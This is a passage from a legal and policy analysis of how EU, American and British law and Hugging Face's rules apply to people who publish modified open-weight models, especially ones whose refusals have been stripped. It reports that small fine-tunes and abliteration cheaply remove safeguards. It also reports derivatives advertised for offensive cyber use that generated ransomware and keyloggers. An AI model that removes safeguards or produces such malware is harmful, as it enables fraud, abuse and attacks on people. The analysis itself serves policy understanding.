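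If a modifier doesn't know the parent model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a systemic-risk parent and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other.

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the compute of many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

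A token is a word or part of a word. A parent with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The table compares some possible changes with this threshold, assuming 100 tokens per example and one pass through the data.

| Change to the parent | Training compute | Compared with the threshold |
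|---|---|---|
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | Equal |
| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times less |
| Fine-tune on 5,000 short examples | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 10 million times less |
| Merge with another model | None | Far below |

The difference in cost is just as large. The Commission's examples assume that an H100, a powerful AI chip, runs at half its peak speed. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take about 135,000 chip-hours, or roughly $400,000 at $3 an hour. The fine-tune on 10 million tokens would take 16 minutes and cost less than a dollar. If the modifier didn't know the parent's compute, the lower fallback threshold would apply, but the fine-tune would still be about 70,000 times below it.

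A modification far below any of these thresholds can remove a model's refusals. In tests by Guo and colleagues, training on 5,000 harmless examples was enough to weaken refusals badly, and abliteration needs no training. The legal test also seems to apply to each modifier's change separately, so many people could modify a model in turn, each removing more of its safety training, without any of them becoming its provider.

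The table simplifies the treatment of merges. The Commission counts the compute that went into the combined weights when deciding whether a merged model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would together exceed it. But most successful merges combine descendants of one parent, and the guidelines don't explain whether to count the parent's training once or twice. Counting it once makes more sense, because that training happened only once.

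Using the same inherited total in the one-third test would be a mistake, because almost any merge of two similar models would then make the person who made it a provider, and the Commission expects few modifications to qualify.

### Why the Commission measures compute

The Commission wanted a test that many different modifiers could apply easily. Compute is fairly easy to estimate, and it rises with both model size and the amount of training data. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the parent model's compute also treats small and large models alike, because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute.

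The threshold also fits the duties it triggers. Someone who crosses it has probably used a lot of new data, which is relevant to the duties on copyright and the training data summary. The model has probably changed enough that companies building on it need new documentation. For systemic-risk models, the Commission adds that the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. That reasoning seems to imply that the original developer should anticipate changes below the threshold, including the removal of refusals.

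The European Commission also wanted to avoid burdening ordinary developers. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning won't make someone a provider. The guidelines describe the compute threshold as mainly forward-looking, since modifiers may use more compute in future.

These are good reasons for a rule about documentation and copyright, but they don't make compute a good measure of safety. A test of refusals would be more relevant, though it would be harder to apply consistently and could make someone a provider by accident.

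Lowering the threshold wouldn't achieve much by itself, because a modifier who becomes a provider has limited duties. They have to document only the modification, and their copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new training data. The technical documentation must include test results, but regulators see it only on request, and the Act exempts many open-source publishers from writing it. Unless the parent is a systemic-risk model, the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the modified model's refusals working.

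If the parent is a systemic-risk model, a modifier who crosses the threshold takes on all the duties that apply to such models and must notify the Commission. Removing refusals is unlikely to cross it. Vonk puts the cost of stripping refusals from GLM-5.3 at $1,200. Even if all of that went on H100 time at $3 an hour, it would buy only about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/4,700 of the fallback threshold for a systemic-risk parent.

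A modifier whose compute use falls below the threshold could arguably still be held responsible, because the compute test is only an indicator. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals from a model that can build working cyberattacks could plausibly change its systemic risk. The guidelines also call for a case-by-case assessment.

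But the European Commission's definition of a general-purpose model explicitly allows exceptions for models above and below its compute threshold. The Commission provides no such exception for modifiers, and the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the rule. A modifier today could reasonably rely on that figure.

### What the open-source exemptions cover

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold may have very few obligations. Providers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write technical documentation or provide information to companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there, as other foreign providers do. They must all still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data. None of these exemptions applies to systemic-risk models.

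A model qualifies for the exemptions only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. A hobbyist who allows only non-commercial use would therefore lose the exemptions. The licence can still forbid particular uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

Publishers must also make public the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use, including its capabilities and limitations. Few model cards describe limitations, so many publishers would fail this condition if they became providers.

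The publisher can't charge for access to the model, though optional paid services are allowed. The European Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the publisher uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. A publisher who gates a risky model on Hugging Face to check who downloads it would probably keep the exemptions, but one who adds visitors' email addresses to a marketing list would not.

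The Act also exempts many open-source AI systems, as opposed to models, but that exemption doesn't remove the duty to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format or the bans in Article 5, including the new one on sexual images.

### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, added the ban. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second provision covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Erotic chatbots that produce only text appear to fall outside the ban, so it does little about most of the language models on Hugging Face that have had their safeguards removed.

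A provider breaks the ban by placing a system on the market, or putting it into service, if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with an app advertised for undressing people. The same applies if the system can reliably be made to produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification", this is foreseeable, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

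The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list possible precautions, such as removing explicit pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and responding to reports. A precaution has to be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate, it must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely to appear, even when people try to get around the precaution in foreseeable ways.

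This test is hard to meet for the publisher of an open image model, who can't enforce a filter on someone else's computer. The law partly allows for this by taking account of how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases", when judging what corrections are reasonable. Cleaning the training data is a more durable precaution than a removable filter, but an adapter can add back what the developer left out.

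Adapters also make it hard to say what counts as "significant technical modification", a phrase the new provisions don't define. If loading an adapter is a minor change, the parent model's developer may have to guard against it, but if the change is significant, only the adapter's publisher is likely to be responsible.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on automated decision-making, supported the ban but wanted careful limits on who is liable. Its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), also called for legitimate uses to be protected. The organisation warned that making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple independent research and leave the market to a few large companies, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). The final law partly addresses this concern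 through its limits on foreseeability and its emphasis on reasonable safeguards.

### Are weights or an adapter an AI system?

The ban applies to AI systems, but much of what people publish on hubs is only part of one. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model isn't a system on its own and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. A Space that digitally undresses people in a web browser is therefore clearly a system. A folder of weights probably isn't, and an adapter is even less complete because it also needs a parent model.

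Some features of the new law support a broader reading. Two of the precautions in the recitals, data cleaning and refusal training, are things a developer does to a model. The reference to open-source releases also suggests that legislators had downloadable AI in mind. But people can also release complete systems as open source, with an interface and all the code, so that reference isn't conclusive.

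Early commentary is divided, sometimes within a single article. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), published on a Swedish digital-rights site, says it isn't self-evident that the ban covers distributing weights, but then describes uploading an adapter made for undressing people as illegal. Köver reports that someone who removes safeguards from an open model is responsible for the modified system as a new development. That is a fair inference for a complete system, but the provisions on the ban don't expressly state it, and it doesn't settle whether weights alone are a system.

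An adapter made to undress people in pictures may be the part that supplies the banned ability, so the law's purpose supports covering it, but the law's wording supports leaving it out. A publisher who also provides a working demo is in a much weaker legal position than one who posts only the adapter, although the person in the picture may suffer the same harm.

The Commission could clarify this soon. It has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). If the final version covers adapters, their publishers will know what enforcement to expect, though a court could still disagree with the guidelines.

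### Hobbyists and private users

Someone who publishes models purely as a hobby may not be a provider. Placing a model or system on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission relies partly on its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, to interpret that phrase. Under the handbook, occasional supply by hobbyists generally isn't commercial, but how regularly people supply a product and what they intend also matter.

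Under that approach, someone who uploads a single merge for fun probably isn't covered. Venice.ai has paying customers, so it clearly carries on a commercial activity. A prolific account such as Huihui-ai is harder to classify. Its output is hardly occasional, but regular publishing doesn't by itself make a hobby commercial. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a hub, and they don't distinguish hobbyists from businesses.

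Hobbyists can rely less on the commercial condition under the ban on sexual images, because the ban also covers "putting into service", which the Act defines without mentioning commercial activity. A hobbyist who runs a free public undressing tool therefore can't safely assume that the ban doesn't apply.

The ban on use does not cover private individuals who create such images on their home computers, although Alexandersson writes that it does. It applies only to a "deployer" who uses the system for that purpose, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The European Parliament and Council changed other definitions in 2026 but not that one. Private users can still be prosecuted under national criminal law, which Alexandersson also expects to handle most of these cases.

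### Fines and enforcement

Different bodies enforce the two sets of rules. The Commission alone enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

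The ban on sexual images is enforced mainly by national authorities. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that small and medium-sized businesses face whichever is lower. For a one-person business with a turnover of €100,000, the maximum would be €7,000, which might still be enough to close a small undressing service.

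Countries also differ in how ready they are. Germany has given the job to its Federal Network Agency. Köver reports that the agency has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

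NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, the day after the ban began to apply. One day is too short to judge the law. But these sites are complete systems with public web addresses, so it is easier to enforce the law against them than against an adapter posted under a pseudonym.

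## What do liability law and American and British statutes add?

Liability law lets people sue a modifier for compensation after they suffer harm, rather than setting rules in advance. It has no compute threshold, so in theory it could apply to any hobbyist. In practice, a victim would struggle to win and might collect nothing even after winning. The best-known American AI statutes apply only to the largest developers, though two lesser-known Californian laws may cover hobbyists. British criminal law on sexual images goes further because it applies even without a commercial purpose.

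### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a hobbyist modifies a model so that it no longer refuses requests, then uploads it under a pseudonym. A fraudster downloads it, uses it to write messages that convincingly imitate a bank's, and empties a pensioner's account with them. The pensioner can't find the fraudster and considers suing the hobbyist for negligence.

In both American and English law, the pensioner must show that the hobbyist owed them a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. Courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if

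B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If testing a model's refusals costs $100 and the possible loss is $1 million, skipping the test is careless when it would have cut the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 10,000. That is a fairly strong argument against someone who damages a medical model by accident, because testing and repair are cheap. It is less clear against someone who removes refusals on purpose. The only real precaution there is not to publish, and its cost includes everything that lawful users would lose.

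Causation is a bigger obstacle, because the pensioner must show that the fraud probably wouldn't have happened without the hobbyist's model. In the earlier scam example, 280 of the 300 people who succeeded with a stripped model would have succeeded without it, so the chance that a given victim lost money because of the model is 20 in 300, or about 7%. A civil court normally requires more than 50%.

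The fraudster's crime also comes between the hobbyist and the loss. English courts rarely hold one person liable for failing to prevent a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing. In 1987 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim against the owner of an empty cinema after vandals started a fire there that damaged neighbouring buildings. American courts put more weight on whether the crime was foreseeable, so a publisher who advertises a model for writing malware would be more exposed than one who advertises it for role-play. Courts in both countries are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so the pensioner's claim could fail even if it met every other requirement.

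A liability claim is easier to make when no criminal is involved. Someone in a mental health crisis might ask a medical fine-tune with damaged safeguards about overdoses, get an answer that the original model would have refused to give, and then overdose. The injury is physical, the answer may have contributed to it directly, and the fine-tune's maker invited health questions. A court would still have to decide how far the user's own choices caused the harm.

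A victim with a good claim still has to find someone to sue. A court can order a model hub to hand over account records, but those may contain only a throwaway email address. If the hobbyist who uploaded the model turns out to be a student abroad, the victim may spend more on lawyers than the student could ever pay.

Under strict product liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. This rule applies mainly to businesses. American courts generally apply it to people in the business of selling a product, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives a defence to someone who supplied a product neither in the course of business nor for profit. The law is also unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed to the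 extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. The defendant in that case was a named company with its own app, unlike an account that gives away weights.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so models on a hub before that date probably fall outside it until someone releases a new version.

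Most hobbyists also fall outside the directive, which excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist's licence forbids commercial use, the software might not count as free, but the hobbyist would usually still fall outside the directive because a product reaches "the market" only through commercial supply.

Under the recitals in the September 2024 text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), uploading free software to an open repository, such as a model hub, doesn't count as supplying it on the market unless the uploader does so commercially. Charging a price is commercial, and so is collecting personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The recitals don't mention donations, so it is less clear whether a prolific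 account that asks for them is acting commercially.

A company that builds a hobbyist's free model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects, but the hobbyist can't. Venice.ai charges for access to a version of GLM 4.7 Flash whose safeguards someone else removed, so it could be liable to European customers for defects in that person's work.

#### When a modification counts as substantial

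A business that modifies someone else's product can become liable as its manufacturer. This happens if the modification is substantial, takes place outside the original manufacturer's control, and the business then supplies the result. Product safety law may define "substantial" for a particular product. Where it doesn't, the directive requires two things:

1. The change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
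2. The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one, or increases the risk.

This suits derivatives better than the AI Act's compute test, because it depends on what the change does, so even abliteration could count.

The word "foresee" creates a problem, though. A careful developer of an open-weight model would write in its risk assessment that people will strip out the model's refusals. If the word is read literally, the stripping might then not count as a substantial modification, and the developer's diligence would help the person who did it. The recitals describe substantial modifications without requiring that they be unforeseen, and a business that releases a stripped model under its own name may count as its manufacturer anyway. A court could probably avoid the odd result, but a defendant could still argue for it from the wording.

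A modifier can also escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defence makes sense for a bicycle with new brakes and a cracked frame, but it is much harder to apply to a fine-tune that has changed nearly every weight, since nobody can point to the part that gives dangerous answers.

A modification is within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Under the recitals, merely making a modification possible, or not forbidding it, isn't consent. But an open licence expressly allows people to modify the model, so a victim could argue that the parent model's developer authorised the modification.

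#### What the victim could recover

Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted personal data. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't qualify by themselves. The defrauded pensioner would therefore get nothing under it. If someone turned a woman's photograph into a sexual image, she would need medical evidence of psychological harm or have to rely on other laws.

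The victim must also show a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A model sold as "uncensored" isn't obviously defective when it answers harmful questions, since the seller promised that it would. But under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the label alone wouldn't protect the seller. A medical assistant that lost its refusals by accident is a clearer example of a defect.

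The rules are generous to claimants who qualify. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the defendant's liability, which lessens the problem of an intervening criminal. A disclaimer in the licence has no effect against the victim.

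The time limit also makes some allowance for anonymity, because the victim's three years to sue start only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But the right to sue normally expires after ten years, so a business that stays anonymous for that long escapes liability.

### Derivatives in the American frontier laws

California came close to making original developers responsible for other people's derivatives. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. A fine-tune below those thresholds would have been a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its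 derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

For the smallest models that SB 1047 covered, the fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the one-third that the European Commission later chose. Under the EU's approach, nobody has duties for a modification below the threshold, while SB 1047 left those duties with the original model's developer. Critics of the bill objected that a developer can't control what strangers do with weights it has already published.

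Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it would impose strict standards based on model size without properly considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Because its standards were based on size, the bill would not have covered a small stripped model used for abuse.

The California Legislature's replacement, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It drops the duty to guard against harm from derivatives and focuses on transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

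New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they align the Act with California's law.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both count fine-tuning toward that total. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. That could suggest that anyone who fine-tunes a model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer, because the parent model's compute counts toward their total.

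The full definitions point the other way. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer is a person who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. California's definition works the same way. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model with 753 billion weights, the size of GLM-5.2, on 10 million tokens uses about

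6 × (753 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is more than two million times too few. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, reaching 10²⁶ would cost about $170 million.

Before releasing a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, a frontier developer must publish a short report covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Nobody has to update the report if a hobbyist substantially modifies the same model.

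New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. Victims can't sue under the Act. The Act allows a large developer to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm, which would include a person who stripped its model's safeguards. It also requires reports of incidents in which unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights leads to death or injury. Stripping safeguards from an open-weight model may not count, because the licence usually authorises modification. Accredited New York universities doing AI research are exempt from the Act.

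California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, could become dangerous enough to need further legislation. They put off addressing community derivatives.

### Two Californian laws that may reach hobbyists

California's AI Transparency Act applies to much smaller publishers. It requires providers of generative AI to embed a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The mark identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. The Act began to apply in August 2026, and on 30 September a new law, SB 1000, rewrote it with immediate effect.

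The original Act covered systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 removed this minimum. The Act now covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The definition doesn't mention payment.

Unlike EU law, California's law also doesn't clearly separate a model from a system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, gives the existing definition of a generative AI system as an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content. A complete image model plausibly fits this definition, so a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tune of one may have to mark its output and either offer a free tool for checking the mark or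 direct people to someone else's. An adapter is less clearly a system, as is also the case under EU law. A fine-tune that produces only text has no output to mark.

The Act also tries to keep the marks in place when other people modify a system. It used to require providers to write this into their licences, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee had removed the marking. Since SB 1000, the process has worked like this:

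1. When licensing a system, the provider tells the licensee about the Act's requirements.
2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.
3. A licensee who gets that notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, including any copies, and to report back.
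4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports doing neither, the provider informs California's Attorney General.

For an open-weight model, the first step could be a paragraph in the licence file. The later steps depend on the provider knowing what happened and who did it. Morrison Foerster notes that providers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. A pseudonymous account that publishes an image model without the marking may not be "identifiable". Copies that people have already downloaded remain unchanged.

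A user can leave out a separate program that marks images after the model produces them. A mark built into the weights is harder to remove, but further training may weaken it. The Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, which gives publishers of open models some room to argue about what is feasible. The marking requirement also doesn't address refusals. A mark makes it easier to identify a fake image of a classmate undressed without consent, but it doesn't prevent someone from making the image.

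Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) summarizes another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish documentation about training data before making a generative AI system, or a "substantial modification" to one, publicly available to Californians. Substantial modifications include fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The requirement applies whether or not users pay.

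This is probably the closest any of these American laws comes to requiring a model card from a hobbyist. It would work for a fine-tune trained on harmful examples, because the publisher would have to describe the dataset. It works poorly for merges and abliteration, which need little or no new data, so a publisher could comply fully without revealing that the model no longer refuses anything. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so a case against a hobbyist seems unlikely.

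### What Congress has and hasn't done

US federal law has no equivalent rule for derivative models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Publishing a model that can make such images isn't an offence under the Act.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A deployer who substantially modifies a system could be liable as though it were the developer. This resembles the EU directive, and a victim would have the same difficulty finding the modifier and collecting compensation.

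Congress could also weaken state rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 legal alert, points to tension between New York's Act and the Trump administration's push for a single federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws. In September 2026, Newsom and OpenAI were both still calling for national AI rules, according to Xinhua. If Congress overrode only the frontier laws, little would change for derivatives, because those laws barely affect them. Overriding the content-marking and training-data rules, or ordinary negligence claims, would have a larger effect.

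### British offences on image tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The term covers anything, including a program or information in electronic form, that someone has made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images or for making them easier to create.

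An adapter fits that wording well. It is information in electronic form, and an adapter trained for this purpose helps a parent model create the images, even though it can't create them alone. The offence therefore doesn't depend on whether an adapter is an AI system, which is a difficulty for the EU's ban. The offence also has no commercial condition, so it covers a hobbyist who gives the adapter away and someone who only keeps it on a laptop.

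The offence covers only models made or adapted to produce abuse images, which doesn't necessarily include a general image model that can produce them if misused. A merge of several pornographic models could be a difficult case if it produces abuse images of children but its maker describes it as a tool for adult content. To judge its purpose, prosecutors would probably look at the training data, the model card and the maker's messages.

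Such an offence could also deter people from testing models for this ability, since a test may create illegal images. In November 2025 the government proposed changes to the bill that would let authorised developers and child protection organisations run these tests. A hobbyist without authorisation wouldn't be protected.

British law on intimate images of adults has concentrated on the people who make and share them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making an intimate image of an adult without consent and of asking someone else to make one. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban creating and supplying nudification tools, which make a clothed person appear naked. That ban would cover an adapter if it defined tools as broadly as the child abuse offence does, but might not if its wording were aimed at finished apps.

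An older law, the Serious Crime Act 2007, may already apply to some publishers. It makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while intending to assist it or believing the crime will happen. This could cover someone who posts an adapter with instructions for digitally undressing classmates, but probably not someone who posts a general model and only suspects that a few users will abuse it.

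These offences avoid many of the problems of a civil claim. Prosecutors don't have to trace a particular image to a particular adapter, and it doesn't matter that the publisher has no money. They still need to find the publisher, who may be anonymous and outside Britain.

### How the rules compare

"Non-commercial modifier" here means an individual who publishes a derivative for free as a hobby.

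| Rule | Does it cover a non-commercial modifier? | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US and England) | Yes, in principle | Carelessness that causes a loss the law compensates |
| Strict product liability (US and UK) | Generally no | Harm from a defective product that a business supplied |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Harm from a defective product supplied commercially; a substantial modification can make the modifier its manufacturer |
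| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Almost never | A modification using more than a third of the parent's training compute |
| EU AI Act, ban on sexual image systems | Possibly, for a complete system; unclear for an adapter | Supplying a system made for banned images, or one that readily makes them and lacks adequate precautions |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | No; smaller changes stayed with the parent's developer | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million |
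| California's SB 53 | No, in practice | Personally using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, in practice | The same |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Probably, for a complete image, video or audio model; unclear for an adapter | Making the system publicly accessible in California |
| California's AB 2013 | Probably | Releasing a generative system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians |
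| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not for publishing a model | Publishing an intimate image without consent |
| British offence on child abuse image-generators | Yes, including for an adapter | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made for such images |
| British ban on nudification tools, as announced | Probably; unclear for an adapter | Creating or supplying such a tool |

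## What can the hubs be made to do?

A hub is much easier to find than most of the people who publish on it, and it can take down a model without knowing who made it. However, the law mostly requires a hub to act against illegal material that someone has reported, and an uncensored language model is rarely illegal. What happens to most of these models therefore depends on the hub's own rules.

### What Hugging Face forbids

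Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and anything that breaks the law. As Stokel-Walker notes, it also bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals doesn't clearly fall under any of these bans, so arguments about safety-stripped language models are usually about what their makers designed them to do.

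One Hugging Face rule comes closer to a general duty of care. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, users must take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Read literally, that could cover someone who merges several pornographic image models without checking what the merged model can generate.

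The company has far more power to remove models than it uses. Its terms of service let it remove any content at its sole discretion, according to ConductAtlas, and its content policy lets it act case by case on models outside the listed categories. It could remove every safety-stripped model on the site under its existing rules.

Hugging Face also has milder options. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* said that when the community flags a model as high risk, the company considers showing it less prominently in feeds and the trending tab, asking the publisher to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. Any visitor can propose the "not for all audiences" tag, but the tag appears only if the model's publisher accepts the proposal.

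Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says that models are harder to judge than pictures or posts. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but has to run a model, or trust its description, to find out what it produces. According to Australia's eSafety regulator, Hugging Face's partner Protect AI already scans uploaded models automatically for malicious code that could attack the person who downloads them. That scan doesn't check how the models answer.

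Cost doesn't explain why hubs don't check openly labelled models more closely. In early 2026, 10a Labs counted at most 1,077 new uploads of uncensored models in a month, or about 36 a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take nine hours a day, roughly the work of one or two people. Finding uncensored models that aren't labelled would cost much more, because somebody would have to test them.

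### The GLM-5.3 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that had done nearly as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at exploiting browser bugs. An account called Audnai had published the derivative with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

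Similar models were still on the site in November. Audnai had an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro and a second abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the account's own tests. Huihui-ai, one of the most prolific producers, offered a model labelled for offensive security. Another account described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had tested the model by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

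Audnai's second GLM-5.3 model is behind a gate, which is one of the steps Hugging Face says it may request, but Audnai could also have added it without being asked. The visible difference between the two models is the name. If Hugging Face treated them differently because of the name, publishers will learn to drop the words "offensive cyber" and upload the same weights again. A hub that acts only on labels gives people a reason to stop labelling, and researchers, users and the hub itself find most of these models today through honest labels.

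Enforcement was uneven before this case too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* described the company removing several models that imitated the Chinese president singing while leaving up similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by the rule against impersonation without consent, which would apply equally to Biden. More recently, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the policy. Journalists sought out these examples, so they can't show what share of violations the company catches, but they do show that it has left up models whose filenames made the violation obvious.

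### Should a hub host them at all?

Experts disagree about whether a hub should host safety-stripped models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but says that is different from giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

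Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who made the stripping tool Heretic, says abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. On this view, the model is a neutral tool and whoever misuses it is responsible. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the method behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn."

Woodward and Weidmann may both be right about different models. Weidmann's argument fits a general chat model that someone has stripped of its refusals so that it will write violent fiction or discuss drugs frankly. It fits badly when the maker advertises ransomware as a feature, because the maker has chosen that use. Woodward's argument is strongest for large, capable parent models like GLM-5.3, where a ready-made copy saves the user considerable money and effort, and weakest for small models that anyone can strip on a laptop in minutes.

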